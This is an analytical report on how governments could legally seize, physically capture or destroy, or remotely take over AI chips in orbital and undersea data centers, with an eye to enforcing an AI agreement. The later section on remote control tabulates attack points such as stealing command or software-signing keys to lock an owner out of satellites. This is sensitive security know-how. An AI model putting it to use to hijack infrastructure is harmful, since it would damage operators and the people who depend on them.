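Larsen (2011), in *The Draft Space Protocol and Jurisdiction over Commercial Space Assets*, explains that governments wrote the treaties mainly with government spacecraft in mind. The same state usually owned, operated and registered such a satellite. Private companies later took over part of the work, but governments did not rewrite the treaties. Today a company from one country can operate a satellite that a second country registered and a third country launched.

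Owning shares in a company does not give a state lawful authority to order a seizure. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) cites reports that Gulf state funds bought $15 billion to $17 billion of stock in SpaceX's $85 billion public offering. LaRivee and Petit accept that such investments do not in themselves give the funds explicit control over satellites or data.

### Can a company move its satellites to another register?

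If a satellite has several launching states, a separate treaty, the Registration Convention of 1975, requires them to decide together which one will register it. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Launch Registration Convention Text*, they can also make separate agreements about jurisdiction and control.

If a company in Luxembourg buys a launch from SpaceX in Florida, the United States is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. Luxembourg probably is one too, because its company procured the launch, although governments disagree about whether a private purchase is enough. If the two states agree to register the satellite in Luxembourg, Luxembourg gains jurisdiction and control over it, but the United States is still liable for damage.

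Only a launching state can be a satellite's state of registry. A small state can therefore register a new satellite if it takes part in the launch and the other launching states agree. Moving a satellite to another register after launch is harder, because the new state must also be a launching state. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Britain removed several Hong Kong companies' satellites from its register and China added them. China qualified because Chinese rockets had launched them.

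Governments do not always follow this scheme. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it had jurisdiction and control over several satellites that a Dutch company had acquired in orbit, although it was not a launching state and did not register them. States can sometimes agree to change which state supervises a satellite, but a company cannot make that change alone.

If SpaceX wanted to move Starmind to a small state's register, it would need the American government's cooperation. American export rules treat some transfers of a satellite's registration to foreigners as exports, which can require a license. A successful transfer would still leave the United States with several holds:

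- SpaceX would still be an American company, subject to American courts and to supervision under Article VI.
- The government would still have to approve launches of replacement satellites from American soil.
- The United States would still be liable for damage as a launching state, which gives it a reason to insist on some control.

Under an AI agreement, the Luxembourg arrangement could even increase the number of states able to order a seizure. Luxembourg could give orders as the state of registry, and the United States could give orders to any American company that operated the satellite or supplied its chips.

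An international organization would be a better choice for keeping any one government from taking charge. An intergovernmental organization can accept the duties of the Registration Convention if most of its members belong to both that convention and the Outer Space Treaty, and the European Space Agency has done so. The parties to an AI agreement could create a similar body. But Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction and control to a "State Party", and an organization is not a state. It also has no police or criminal courts. Its members would have to agree on who could give orders to the operator, and they could require several governments to approve each order.

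States could give a data center on land the same immunity they give embassies and the United Nations headquarters in New York, which they promise not to enter without permission. This would cost much less than launching one into orbit. The members would have to trust the host state to keep its promise, but an orbital data center would require similar trust in a registry state with authority over the operator.

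### How would a government use its authority?

A government might begin with informal pressure. *Space race or space divide*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, reports that during the conflict between the United States and Iran, the American government pressured commercial satellite operators into stopping sales of images of the region. It does not name the companies. The episode shows that operators may give way to a government, but they withheld images from customers, which does not establish that they would hand over their computers.

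A government could gain use of the chips by buying computing time. The US Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president require companies to put certain defense contracts ahead of other orders. The company would be paid and would keep its equipment, but if the government used the computing time for work the AI agreement banned, this would be a seizure under the definition used here.

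Licensing also gives officials leverage. The FCC can modify or revoke a satellite operator's license through legal proceedings, and SpaceX still needs the agency's approval for most of the satellites planned for Starmind. Revoking the license would only make it illegal for SpaceX to use the satellites' radios, so to gain use of the chips, officials would have to threaten revocation unless the company cooperated. SpaceX could challenge such a threat in court, but it might comply rather than risk the whole constellation.

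### The president's power over radio stations

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the US president a more direct power. He can use it after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve US neutrality. If he judges it necessary for national security or defense, he may close any station for radio communication and remove its equipment. He may also authorize a government department to use or control the station and its equipment. The government has to pay just compensation, but the owner cannot prevent the takeover by refusing the money. An owner who rejects the government's figure receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

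Presidents have taken over radio before. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over private radio stations under an earlier law. Franklin Roosevelt set up a system for controlling and closing stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A satellite with an FCC license is a radio station, called a "space station" in the agency's rules. Whether the president could also take over its AI chips is less certain. One argument for this power is that the statute covers a station's equipment as well as its transmitter, and the computer on a Starmind satellite would share the radio's structure and power supply. But Congress wrote the law to control communication, and a chip training a model is not communicating with anyone. No known court decision settles the question.

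The government could get much of what it wanted even if a court ruled that the law did not cover the chips. Starmind would send its data to the ground through Starlink, whose satellites and ground antennas are radio stations, so whoever controlled those stations could decide which customers reached the computers. SpaceX's laser links between satellites might fall outside the law's definition of radio, but this would matter little if the data still had to reach the ground by radio. Giving the chips new work over those links would also require access codes or the company's help, which is a question of technical control.

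A data center on land raises this issue less, because it is not a radio station. The cables that connect it to its users fall under a separate provision for wire networks, which the president can use only in a war or a threat of war. The president can use the radio provision in other emergencies too, so moving chips from Texas into orbit could give the president an additional emergency power over them.

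The president would also need such a statute to seize chips on land. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Almost two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and the government returned the mills. A company might win a similar case over AI chips but get them back too late to prevent a breakout, which might take less than two weeks.

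Other governments also have emergency laws. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian equipment and facilities after a mobilization order. The law would give Beijing a legal basis for seizing HiCloud's servers and a Chinese company's satellites, although Beijing already works closely with those companies and might never need to use it.

### Are orbital data centers in a legal vacuum?

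Sharma argues in JURIST that orbital computers are entering a legal vacuum. His example is a data breach on a SpaceX satellite that holds information about people in India or Europe. The users' countries claim authority over the data, but the space treaties do not require the American government to enforce foreign privacy laws, and an Indian inspector cannot board the satellite. Sharma adds that several regulators, whom he does not name, privately acknowledge that no mechanism exists for inspection or seizure in orbit.

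Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026), two lawyers at a Lisbon firm, write in *In orbit* that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum". They say that the first layer of law for a satellite comes from its state of registry, and that other layers depend on where the company does business and whose data it handles. They agree with Sharma that several governments may make competing claims and that it is still uncertain how European privacy law applies to data in orbit.

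Giannoni-Crystal narrows the disagreement by separating the authority to make a rule from the power to enforce it. Many states can claim that their privacy laws apply to a satellite, but they may be unable to punish an operator with no property or staff in their territory. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from app stores in Italy, but people could still reach the website. Giannoni-Crystal expects orbital operators to keep ground stations, assets or customers in some countries for the near future, so regulators there will have something to act against. She warns that this could change if companies can operate almost entirely in space.

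LaRivee and Petit also describe a gap in the law, arguing that no legal framework settles who owns data in orbit or how companies may use it. They accept that governments are responsible for the satellites themselves. This gap would not hinder a government that wants the chips, because it does not need to own the customers' data to seize them.

The legal vacuum therefore exists for a foreign regulator, but much less for the state of registry. When that state is also the operator's home, as with the American projects, its courts can order executives to act, fine the company or jail people who refuse. Sharma is right that a bailiff cannot carry the server away, but a government that wanted to use the chips would have good reason to leave them in place.

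Some proposals would strengthen the registry state's position further. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe proposes that regulators treat an American-licensed satellite as American soil for privacy and export rules. Other countries' data laws would apply only where data entered or left a ground station. Yaffe is an executive at Aetherflux, which plans orbital data centers and would benefit from one set of rules. His proposal would simplify the rules for companies but leave customers' governments with less say over a satellite if its registry state misused it.

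Those governments could still control access to their markets. According to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, one provision of the proposed EU Space Act would allow companies that first process data from space to supply it in the European Union only if it came from satellites in the EU's register. The Act's text was still changing in July 2026. An operator could lose its European customers under a rule like this, but the rule would not give Europe the use of the operator's chips.

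### Authority by site

The table assumes that no AI agreement or other treaty has given the site special immunity.

| Site | State with authority | Lawful means of seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waters or territorial sea (all Microsoft and HiCloud sites so far) | Coastal state | Requisition, court order, license conditions or police action, as on land |
| Commercial data center on the seabed in the EEZ | Coastal state, under Article 60 | Orders to the operator, new conditions on its permit, or requisition under national law |
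| Noncommercial site in the EEZ | Disputed between the coastal state and the states that built it | Orders by the builders to their operator, or by the coastal state if it shows interference with its rights |
| Commercial data center on a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles | Coastal state, under Article 80 | Same as for a commercial site in the EEZ |
| Fixed site in the Area | Probably the state that authorized it, as well as the operator's home state | Orders to the company under national law |
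| Ship carrying servers on the high seas | Flag state, as well as the operator's home state | Orders to the owner or captain, or requisition by the flag state |
| American-registered satellite with an American operator | United States | Defense contracts, court orders, pressure through licenses, and possibly emergency control of radio stations |
| Chinese-registered satellite with a Chinese operator | China | Orders to the company, or requisition after a mobilization order |
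| Satellite in a small state's register with an American operator | The small state and the United States | Orders by the small state as registry, or by the United States to the company |
| Satellite in an international organization's register | Whoever the members' agreement names, as well as the operator's home state | A joint decision of the members, or a national order to the operator |

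## Could an attacker capture or destroy the hardware?

A state might try to take a data center's hardware by force if it has no authority over the data center or if the operator refuses its orders. Ordinary ships could lift the undersea data centers that companies have built so far. In orbit, spacecraft have caught and moved satellites, but no spacecraft now flying is publicly known to have brought another satellite back to Earth. Destroying an undersea data center or a satellite is easier than capturing it, but the attacker gains no computing power.

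### Lifting a vessel off the seabed

Operators must be able to lift an undersea data center to repair it, and anyone with similar ships can lift it too. Microsoft's crew raised Northern Isles from 36 meters in a day with a barge, a crane and ten winches. HiCloud's Hainan modules are far heavier, at 1,300 tonnes each, but the companies that build oil platforms and offshore wind farms have crane ships that can lift more. A tube the size of Northern Isles also displaces about 75 cubic meters of seawater, so buoyancy supports roughly 77 tonnes of its weight until it reaches the surface.

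The chips would stop working during the lift, because disconnecting the cable cuts off their power. The captor would then have to take the vessel to a port, open it and install the chips in another data center. The operator would notice the lost connection at once. A foreign crew would also be close to the host state's coast, where the host's navy could stop it. The host state would not need to lift the vessel, because it could occupy the shore station.

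### What five kilometers of water cost the CIA

Deeper water would rule out divers and ordinary cranes. A determined state could still attempt a recovery, as the CIA did in Project Azorian when it tried to raise the Soviet submarine K-129 from the floor of the Pacific. The submarine had sunk in 1968 in about 16,500 feet (5,000 m) of water, about 67 times the depth of the previous deepest submarine salvage, which the U.S. Naval Institute puts at 245 feet.

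The CIA's *Project AZORIAN* describes a six-year effort to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1970 engineers concluded that only a giant claw, lowered from a ship, could lift it. Contractors built the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, over the next four years, and the businessman Howard Hughes provided a cover story about seabed mining. The project cost about $800 million, or more than $4 billion in today's money.

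The ship reached the site in July 1974. Its crew lowered the claw on a string of steel pipe, adding one 60-foot section at a time, and gripped a 1,750-ton piece of the submarine. The piece broke apart on the way up, and part of it fell back. The CIA's accounts disagree about where it broke. *Project AZORIAN* says about halfway up, while *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* says a third of the way.

The depth made the operation slow, expensive and only partly successful, but the CIA still reached the submarine. Soviet ships watched much of the operation without intervening. The CIA then planned a second attempt, which the White House canceled after the press exposed the project and the Soviet Union sent a ship to guard the site.

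Nobody could lift a declared data center with the same secrecy, because the parties to the agreement would know where it was and its operator would be monitoring it. But K-129 was a broken wreck, while a data center would be intact and would probably have lifting points for its own repair crews. The technology has also spread since 1974, and an American oil company later converted the Glomar Explorer for deep-sea drilling.

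An owner could make capture harder by leaving out the lifting points and never servicing the vessel. Without servicing, the owner would lose 38 percent of the chips in five years at Forethought's failure rate. The hull would have to withstand about 500 times atmospheric pressure, compared with less than five times at the depth of Northern Isles.

Depth gives less protection against destruction than against capture, because the attacker does not have to bring anything up. A vessel on the seabed cannot move out of the way, and many navies could wreck one in shallow water. Far fewer could reach a vessel at 5,000 meters, but its cable would still have to come ashore, where an attacker could reach it.

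### Cutting the cable

An attacker who cuts the cable stops everyone from using the chips without damaging them. The cable industry counts about 150 to 200 seabed cable faults a year worldwide, mostly from fishing gear and anchors, so a saboteur can easily claim that a cut was an accident.

Several recent cases in the Baltic Sea show how hard it is to disprove such a claim. In November 2024, two data cables broke within about a day of each other, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other between Finland and Germany. Suspicion fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese cargo ship that had passed over both. Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the crew had dropped the anchor on purpose.

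On Christmas Day 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, along with four data cables. Finnish authorities boarded the Eagle S, an oil tanker coming from Russia, and prosecutors charged three of its officers, who denied wrongdoing. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without settling whether the damage was deliberate. Sweden seized another ship, the Vezhen, in January 2025 after a cable to Latvia broke. About a week later, the Swedish prosecutor concluded that the break was an accident caused by bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

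In all three cases, investigators quickly identified a ship, but proving intent, let alone a government order, was much harder. A state could therefore disable an undersea data center with a fair chance of escaping blame.

An undersea data center needs both power and data, so cutting either cable could disable it until someone repaired the cable. Crews fixed the data cable between Finland and Germany in about ten days, but the power cable to Estonia was out of service for almost six months. A second cable on a different route would help, as would a local power supply like Lingang's wind farm, although an attacker could damage those too.

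### Catching a satellite

To capture a satellite, a spacecraft first has to match its position and velocity. At 650 kilometers, the altitude Google proposes, satellites travel at about 7.5 kilometers a second. If the chasing spacecraft is already in the same orbital plane, its controllers can lower its orbit slightly, so that it circles Earth faster, and raise it again when it catches up. This takes little fuel, but it can take days or weeks.

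Moving to a different plane takes much more fuel. The required change in speed, Δv, depends on the satellite's speed, v, and the angle between the two planes, θ:

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

- 1 degree: 0.13 kilometers a second
- 10 degrees: 1.3 kilometers a second
- 60 degrees: 7.5 kilometers a second, nearly as much as it takes to reach orbit from the ground

An attacker would therefore normally launch the chaser directly into the target's plane. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Russia launched its four most recent probable anti-satellite prototypes into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. Dawn-dusk orbits help the attacker because satellites at the same altitude there share nearly the same plane. One chaser could visit many of them without much fuel, especially in a tight cluster like Google's.

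After the rendezvous, the chaser has to take hold of the target with a docking mechanism or a robotic arm. China's Shijian-21 did this with a dead navigation satellite, Beidou-2 G2, in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. SpaceNews reports that Shijian-21 approached the satellite in late December 2021, docked with it, and raised both satellites by 3,000 kilometers with a large engine burn on 22 January 2022. Shijian-21 let go four days later and returned to geostationary orbit.

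Nobody outside China is known to have watched Shijian-21 dock with the dead satellite. *A Chinese space tug just grappled a dead satellite* (2022) reports that the docking took place in daylight, when the tracking company ExoAnalytic Solutions could not see it with its telescopes. The company found Shijian-21 again after the spacecraft had pulled the satellite away. This is strong evidence that the capture succeeded, but it does not show how Shijian-21 held the satellite.

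The Mission Robotic Vehicle, an American spacecraft with two robotic arms, launched on 21 July 2026 (NASA, 2026). SpaceLogistics, a subsidiary of the defense company Northrop Grumman, operates it, and the US Naval Research Laboratory built its robotic equipment. According to DVIDS's *Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites Launches into Orbit* (2026), the spacecraft is designed to grapple satellites that have no fittings for servicing. It needs about a year to reach geostationary orbit, so by December 2026 it had not worked on any satellite there.

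Both spacecraft work far above the low orbits planned for data centers. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched Xiyuan-0, a satellite with a flexible robotic arm, to demonstrate servicing, refueling and debris removal in low Earth orbit. The U.S. Space Force lists the launch but gives no results.

A working satellite is also harder to catch than a dead one, because its operator can move it. SpaceNews reports that when an American satellite came within about 73 kilometers of two Chinese test satellites in January 2022, both Chinese satellites left the area within two days. Forethought says SpaceX's satellites already make more than 300,000 automatic maneuvers a year to avoid collisions. Maneuvering might not let a satellite escape a determined pursuer, but it would lengthen the chase and make the pursuer use more fuel.

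### A captor still has to use the chips

Capturing a satellite does not give an attacker use of its chips. Forethought points out that designers can leave out docking ports, external data connections and removable storage, so the attacker would have nothing to plug into. The attacker would need to command the satellite to run its chips in orbit, and an attacker who could do that from the ground would not need to capture it.

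Bringing the satellite back to Earth is much harder than towing it. A satellite in low orbit has to lose more than 7 kilometers per second of speed before it can land, and air resistance normally removes most of that speed. The resulting heat destroys a satellite that has no heat shield, so the attacker would have to put it inside a spacecraft built to survive reentry.

American astronauts on a space shuttle retrieved two stranded communications satellites in 1984 and brought them back to Earth. But the owners wanted them back, the astronauts worked on them by hand, and the shuttles stopped flying in 2011. China and the United States both have reusable spaceplanes, but neither country has publicly used one to bring back another satellite. SpaceX's Starship may eventually carry large cargo down from orbit, but a 70-meter Starmind satellite would still have to be folded or cut up to fit inside.

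The chips would be a poor reward for this effort. The table uses Nvidia's reference figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for the vessel and the station module, and an assumed 10^15 operations a second for each GPU. The module comes from a Starcloud station design that, according to Forethought, has computing modules of about 40 megawatts each attached to a central spine.

| Captured object | GPUs | Objects needed for 100,000 GPUs | Time for one object to reach 10^24 FLOP |
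|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind satellite | 72 | 1,389 | 5 months |
| Undersea vessel the size of Northern Isles | 96 | 1,042 | 4 months |
| Proposed Starcloud module | 16,000 | 7 | 17 hours |
| Large data center on land | 100,000 | 1 | 2.8 hours |

Shijian-21 spent about a month with its target, from the approach to the release. At that pace, a single spacecraft would need 116 years to capture 1,390 satellites, and 100 spacecraft would need 14 months. A barge that lifted one undersea vessel a day would need almost three years to collect 1,042. This is a reason to divide the chips among many small units. Large modules would lose much of this protection, and their docking ports might also make them easier to grab.

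### Is an orbital data center easier to destroy?

Forethought judges that moving a data center to orbit makes its data much safer from theft but its hardware easier to destroy. Orbit almost eliminates two of the main ways to steal a model's weights, bribing on-site staff and breaking into the building. Thieves could still attack the satellite's ground systems or tamper with the satellite before launch. The hardware is easier to destroy because satellites follow predictable paths that anyone with a telescope or radar can track, and they have no walls or soldiers around them.

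A missile that can hit a satellite costs tens of millions of dollars, by Forethought's estimate, while a replacement satellite costs only a few million. The attacker would therefore spend more than the defender on each exchange. Those satellite costs suit an internet satellite better than one full of AI chips, however. Forethought elsewhere puts the value of the chips in one satellite at about $9 million. Its cost estimates for a gigawatt of orbital computing imply these totals for a 175-kilowatt Starmind satellite:

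- At $250 per kilogram: $48.2 billion × 0.000175 = $8.4 million
- At today's launch price: about $100 billion × 0.000175 = $17.5 million

A missile at the low end of "tens of millions" might then cost about as much as its target. The defender's cost advantage would be smaller than in Forethought's comparison, and a state trying to stop a dangerous AI project might not care about the price anyway.

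The number of targets matters more. At $20 million per missile, shooting down 1,390 satellites would cost about $28 billion even if every missile hit, more than twice what the satellites would cost at $250 per kilogram. On land, the same chips could be in one building, which a few conventional missiles could destroy. Forethought's finding is convincing for a single satellite, but a large, spread-out constellation would be harder to destroy than an equivalent data center on land, and Forethought itself judges that the defender would probably have the advantage.

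An attack on a satellite kills nobody and does not cross a border, whereas an attack on a data center on land would have to get past a state's air defenses and strike its territory. Governments might therefore be more willing to order an attack on a satellite, even where it is harder to carry out.

### Weapons in orbit in 2026

The United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests. China hit an old weather satellite with a ground-launched missile in 2007, and the U.S. Space Force says in a fact sheet that this weapon developed into an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit. Other weapons could disable satellites without breaking them up. The Space Force also warns that China could have lasers powerful enough to damage a satellite's structure by the mid-to-late 2020s. According to Forethought, American intelligence agencies believe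 China is also working on microwave weapons against satellite electronics.

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" to defend its forces. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, calls this the most direct public acknowledgment by an American official so far. Meink would not say what kind of weapons they were, how many were in orbit or when they were launched. Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space. The ministry's quoted reply did not address a journalist's question about whether China had deployed similar weapons.

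China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in late October, according to four anonymous sources in the Reuters report *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). One source said the weapon was part of a system that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile. China had launched the weapon several months earlier. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew about the test, but a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said the embassy was not aware of it.

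Two of Reuters' sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* notes that Reuters did not say whether the weapon hit anything. The test therefore shows that China is developing such weapons, but not that one can destroy a satellite, let alone hundreds.

Governments have so far held back from destroying each other's satellites. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries developing ways to interfere with satellites, and finds that only nondestructive methods are in use in current wars. It also reports growing interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which would fly near a valuable satellite to protect it. Guarding a thousand data-center satellites this way would be expensive.

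### Debris and nuclear explosions

Debris is one reason an attacker might not destroy a satellite. A one-kilogram fragment that strikes a satellite at 10 kilometers a second carries 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test, which destroyed one of its own dead satellites, created about 1,500 fragments large enough to track. The Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 tracked pieces from tests by four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

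Air resistance removes debris from very low orbits within weeks or months, but debris at 800 kilometers or more can stay in orbit for decades. Debris would therefore remain a danger for much longer in Starmind's higher orbits than in its lower ones. A hit on Google's tightly packed cluster would scatter fragments among neighboring satellites and might disable several of them. In the worst case, fragments from destroyed satellites would destroy others in a chain reaction called Kessler syndrome.

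The debris from missile strikes discourages attacks by countries that depend on satellites, but a reckless attacker could use debris as a weapon. Forethought warns that a state with little in orbit to lose could threaten to release debris across a whole orbital shell. This would take far fewer weapons than hitting each satellite separately.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would be even less selective. It would damage nearby satellites directly, and Earth's magnetic field would trap some of its radiation in belts that other satellites would pass through for months. In 1962, a 1.4-megaton American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific disabled several satellites this way. Memory errors in Google's radiation tests suggest that AI chips could be vulnerable too.

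The U.S. Space Force says Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. In November 2026 German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch it within the year. CBS News notes that NATO officials have not publicly confirmed this, and that in 2024 Russia denied American claims that it was developing such a weapon. A nuclear burst would destroy computing power on a large scale without giving anyone the use of the chips. It would also harm Russia's own satellites and those of China, which had 1,506 payloads in orbit by mid-2026.

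Chips on the seabed would be safe from radiation and orbital debris, because water blocks the radiation and the debris would never reach them. An attacker would have to target the vessels holding the chips, or the vessels' cables.

### Could the owner outlast an attack by launching replacements?

Forethought argues that the defender has an advantage because an attacker has to maneuver a weapon to each satellite, while the owner can launch replacements in batches. The size of this advantage depends on how often the owner can launch. One Starship could carry about 57 Starmind satellites by SpaceX's estimate of their weight, or about 20 by Forethought's heavier estimates.

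| Starship flights a year | Replacement satellites a year |
|---|---|
| 4, as in 2026 up to mid-November | 80 to 228 |
| 145, the current regulatory limit | 2,900 to 8,265 |

An attacker who destroyed one satellite a day would soon deplete the constellation at the 2026 launch rate, but at 145 flights a year the owner could launch replacements several times faster than the attacker destroyed them. Replacements would not help if the orbit was full of debris or radiation. The owner would also need a stock of finished satellites and chips, and a working launch site, which the attacker could bomb. An AI agreement that limited chip production would make spares harder to obtain.

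Even a successful replacement program could be too slow to matter in a breakout, which might last less than two weeks. The constellation's size would also make it harder for the coalition to stop someone who had already seized control of it. With 1,390 satellites whose chips could work together, the seizer could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Destroying half the satellites at the start would delay the result by only 12 days. To stretch the run to six months, the coalition would have to destroy about 1,300 of them at the start.

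## Could a state take control without touching the hardware?

Nobody works inside a satellite or a sealed vessel on the seabed, so the operator has to run it remotely. A state that can direct the operator's staff or use the operator's command system can decide what the chips do without going near them. For most planned sites, this would be the easiest kind of seizure.

### From a user to orbit and back

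Mint's *Why are SpaceX lenders worried about Elon Musk* reports that Google sent a prompt to its test satellite in October 2026, and that the Gemma 4 language model on board answered with a haiku about being in space. On a commercial network such as SpaceX's planned Starmind, a question would probably travel like this:

1. The user sends the question over the internet to the operator's servers on the ground.
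2. Those servers check the user's account and pick a satellite with free chips.
3. Optical fiber carries the question to a ground station, whose antenna transmits it to a Starlink satellite.
4. Starlink satellites pass it by laser to the chosen Starmind satellite.
5. The chips run the model, and the answer returns by the same route.

The ground segment of an orbital data center consists of the antennas, control rooms, networks and staff on Earth. Forethought calls it "the weak link" because it is vulnerable to the same cyberattacks and supply-chain attacks as a data center on land.

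Controllers also need a command channel to steer the satellite, restart its computers and install new software. The satellite accepts only commands with a valid code, which the controllers make with a secret number called a command key. Software updates normally need a signature made with another secret key.

A state could step in at six points:

| Point | What the state could do | What it would gain |
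|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts and job queue | Make the operator run the state's jobs first | Use of the chips, within the limits of the operator's software |
| Control-room staff | Order, bribe or threaten them | Use of the chips while the staff cooperate |
| Command keys | Demand or steal them, then send its own commands | Use of the chips, if it also has a working antenna and the operator does not change the keys in time |
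| Antennas | Occupy them or switch them off | Interruption only, unless it also has the keys |
| Ground networks | Cut or block the fiber | Interruption only, if the operator encrypts the traffic |
| Software updates | Obtain the signing key and install its own software | Use of the chips, possibly for good |

Software updates are the most dangerous of these routes because new software can make a satellite reject its owner's keys. A locked-out satellite owner cannot send a technician to disconnect the power and reinstall the system, as an owner on land could, so a successful takeover could last until the hardware wears out.

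A government would gain little by occupying a single ground station on its own territory, because a constellation with laser links can route its traffic through stations in other countries.

To protect a model's weights from theft during assembly, Forethought suggests launching satellites "empty" and uploading the weights later over an encrypted link. But a satellite that accepts new models from the ground is also more useful to a seizer, who could upload a different one. Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, and assume a radio link of 1 gigabit a second:

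- Upload time: 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours
- Passes over one antenna, at about 10 minutes each: 27

Someone with only one antenna would have to repeat the upload for every satellite. Starlink's relays would keep each satellite in constant contact with the ground, so an upload through them would take an afternoon and could go to many satellites at once. Anyone who wanted to use a whole constellation quickly would therefore want the relay network as well as the keys.

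### Power and data that come ashore

A user's question takes a simpler route to an undersea data center than to an orbital one. It goes to the operator's servers, then through a shore station and along a cable to the vessel. A state could still interfere with the operator's staff, accounts, keys or software updates. The vessel doesn't need antennas, but it depends on the shore station, which is on some state's coast, for its data and usually its power.

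A government that controlled the building could cut the power and offer to restore it if the operator ran the government's jobs. The operator might agree because it would lose money every hour the power was off.

A local wind farm like the one off Shanghai would not free the operator from this pressure, because the host state has authority over the wind farm too.

A coalition could run cables from a vessel to two countries. If either cable could supply the whole site, neither government could shut it down alone. However, each government would have a shore station from which it could try to send commands, so the second cable would not protect the site against a takeover.

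Satellites make their own electricity, so no government on Earth can cut it off. This protects an honest operator from blackmail, but it also helps whoever seizes control of the satellite. A satellite that had already received a training program and its data could keep working even if every ground station stopped transmitting to it. To prevent this, the designers would have to program it to stop when it lost contact.

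### Attacks that interrupt without taking over

Attackers have interrupted satellite services many times. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers got into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat and sent commands to customers' modems. Forethought notes that this single break-in on the ground disabled thousands of modems across Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

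The satellite kept working. The attackers had taken over part of the control system but used it only to break equipment. The attack is good evidence that one weakness in a central management system can expose thousands of machines at once. It is weaker evidence that a state could operate a company's satellites, because that requires more than sending commands that do damage.

Jamming, a cruder method, drowns out a radio signal with noise. According to Forethought, Russia used battlefield jammers against Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, but SpaceX largely overcame them with software updates that made the signal hop between frequencies. In 2026 Iran combined jamming on several radio bands with false GPS signals, and more than 80 percent of data packets were lost. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore the service.

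A state could therefore disrupt the links near its own territory, at least for a while. But jamming one region would not cut off ground stations on another continent, and the state could not use jamming to give a satellite new work. SpaceX responded to jamming during a war by remotely sending new software that changed how its network behaved. A state that gained control of the company's update system could make changes just as quickly.

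Outsiders came closer to a takeover in one well-known case. A commission of the US Congress reported in 2011 that someone had interfered twice in 2008 with Terra, a NASA Earth-observation satellite, and had completed every step needed to command it. They sent no commands, and the commission did not identify them. Terra was a government satellite launched in 1999, so the case does not show how well a modern company would defend its network.

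### Who can launch the replacements?

A state or company can also pressure a satellite operator by refusing to launch replacement satellites. SpaceX could do this to its competitors. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to make SpaceX the world's only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years, and suggests that SpaceX could use that time to establish lasting dominance in the market for orbital data centers.

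Google used a SpaceX rocket to launch its test satellite. Mint reports that Google plans to use Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029 to launch several satellites with about a data-center rack's worth of computing power. If Blue Origin can get New Glenn flying again in time, Google will depend less on SpaceX.

SpaceX depends on Starship as well. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Dataconomy, the company warns that any failure or delay in developing the rocket would "delay or limit" its growth strategy. The American government must approve each Starship launch from American soil, so officials could hold up the replacements until SpaceX gave them computing time.

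Refusing to launch replacements works slowly, because the fleet would lose its chips only gradually. It could persuade a company that wants to stay in business for decades, but it could not stop a breakout that lasts two weeks. It also would not help other countries if the United States seized the chips, because the United States would control the rockets too.

### Lenders who wanted the chips kept on Earth

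Lenders are a practical test case for whether anyone could recover chips from orbit, because they usually have a clear legal right to take back collateral when a borrower stops paying, and they lose money if they cannot.

In late 2026 SpaceX arranged more than $40 billion of financing, called Project Saturn, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* compares the deal to aircraft leasing. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years, and SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. If SpaceX defaulted, the creditors would want to repossess and sell the chips.

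On 20 November the Financial Times reported that the lenders had tried to bar SpaceX from launching those chips. According to Mint, the lenders wanted a guarantee that the collateral would stay on Earth because they feared they could not retrieve it from orbit. SpaceX said the chips would go to data centers on Earth. It is unclear whether the final contracts require this.

The lenders' request supports the view that bringing chips back from orbit is impractical, since they had a strong financial reason to consider it. It is much weaker evidence about seizure by a state. A lender needs hardware it can sell to another data center, whereas a state wants computing time and can leave the chips where they are. Unlike a lender, a state can also threaten to arrest people.

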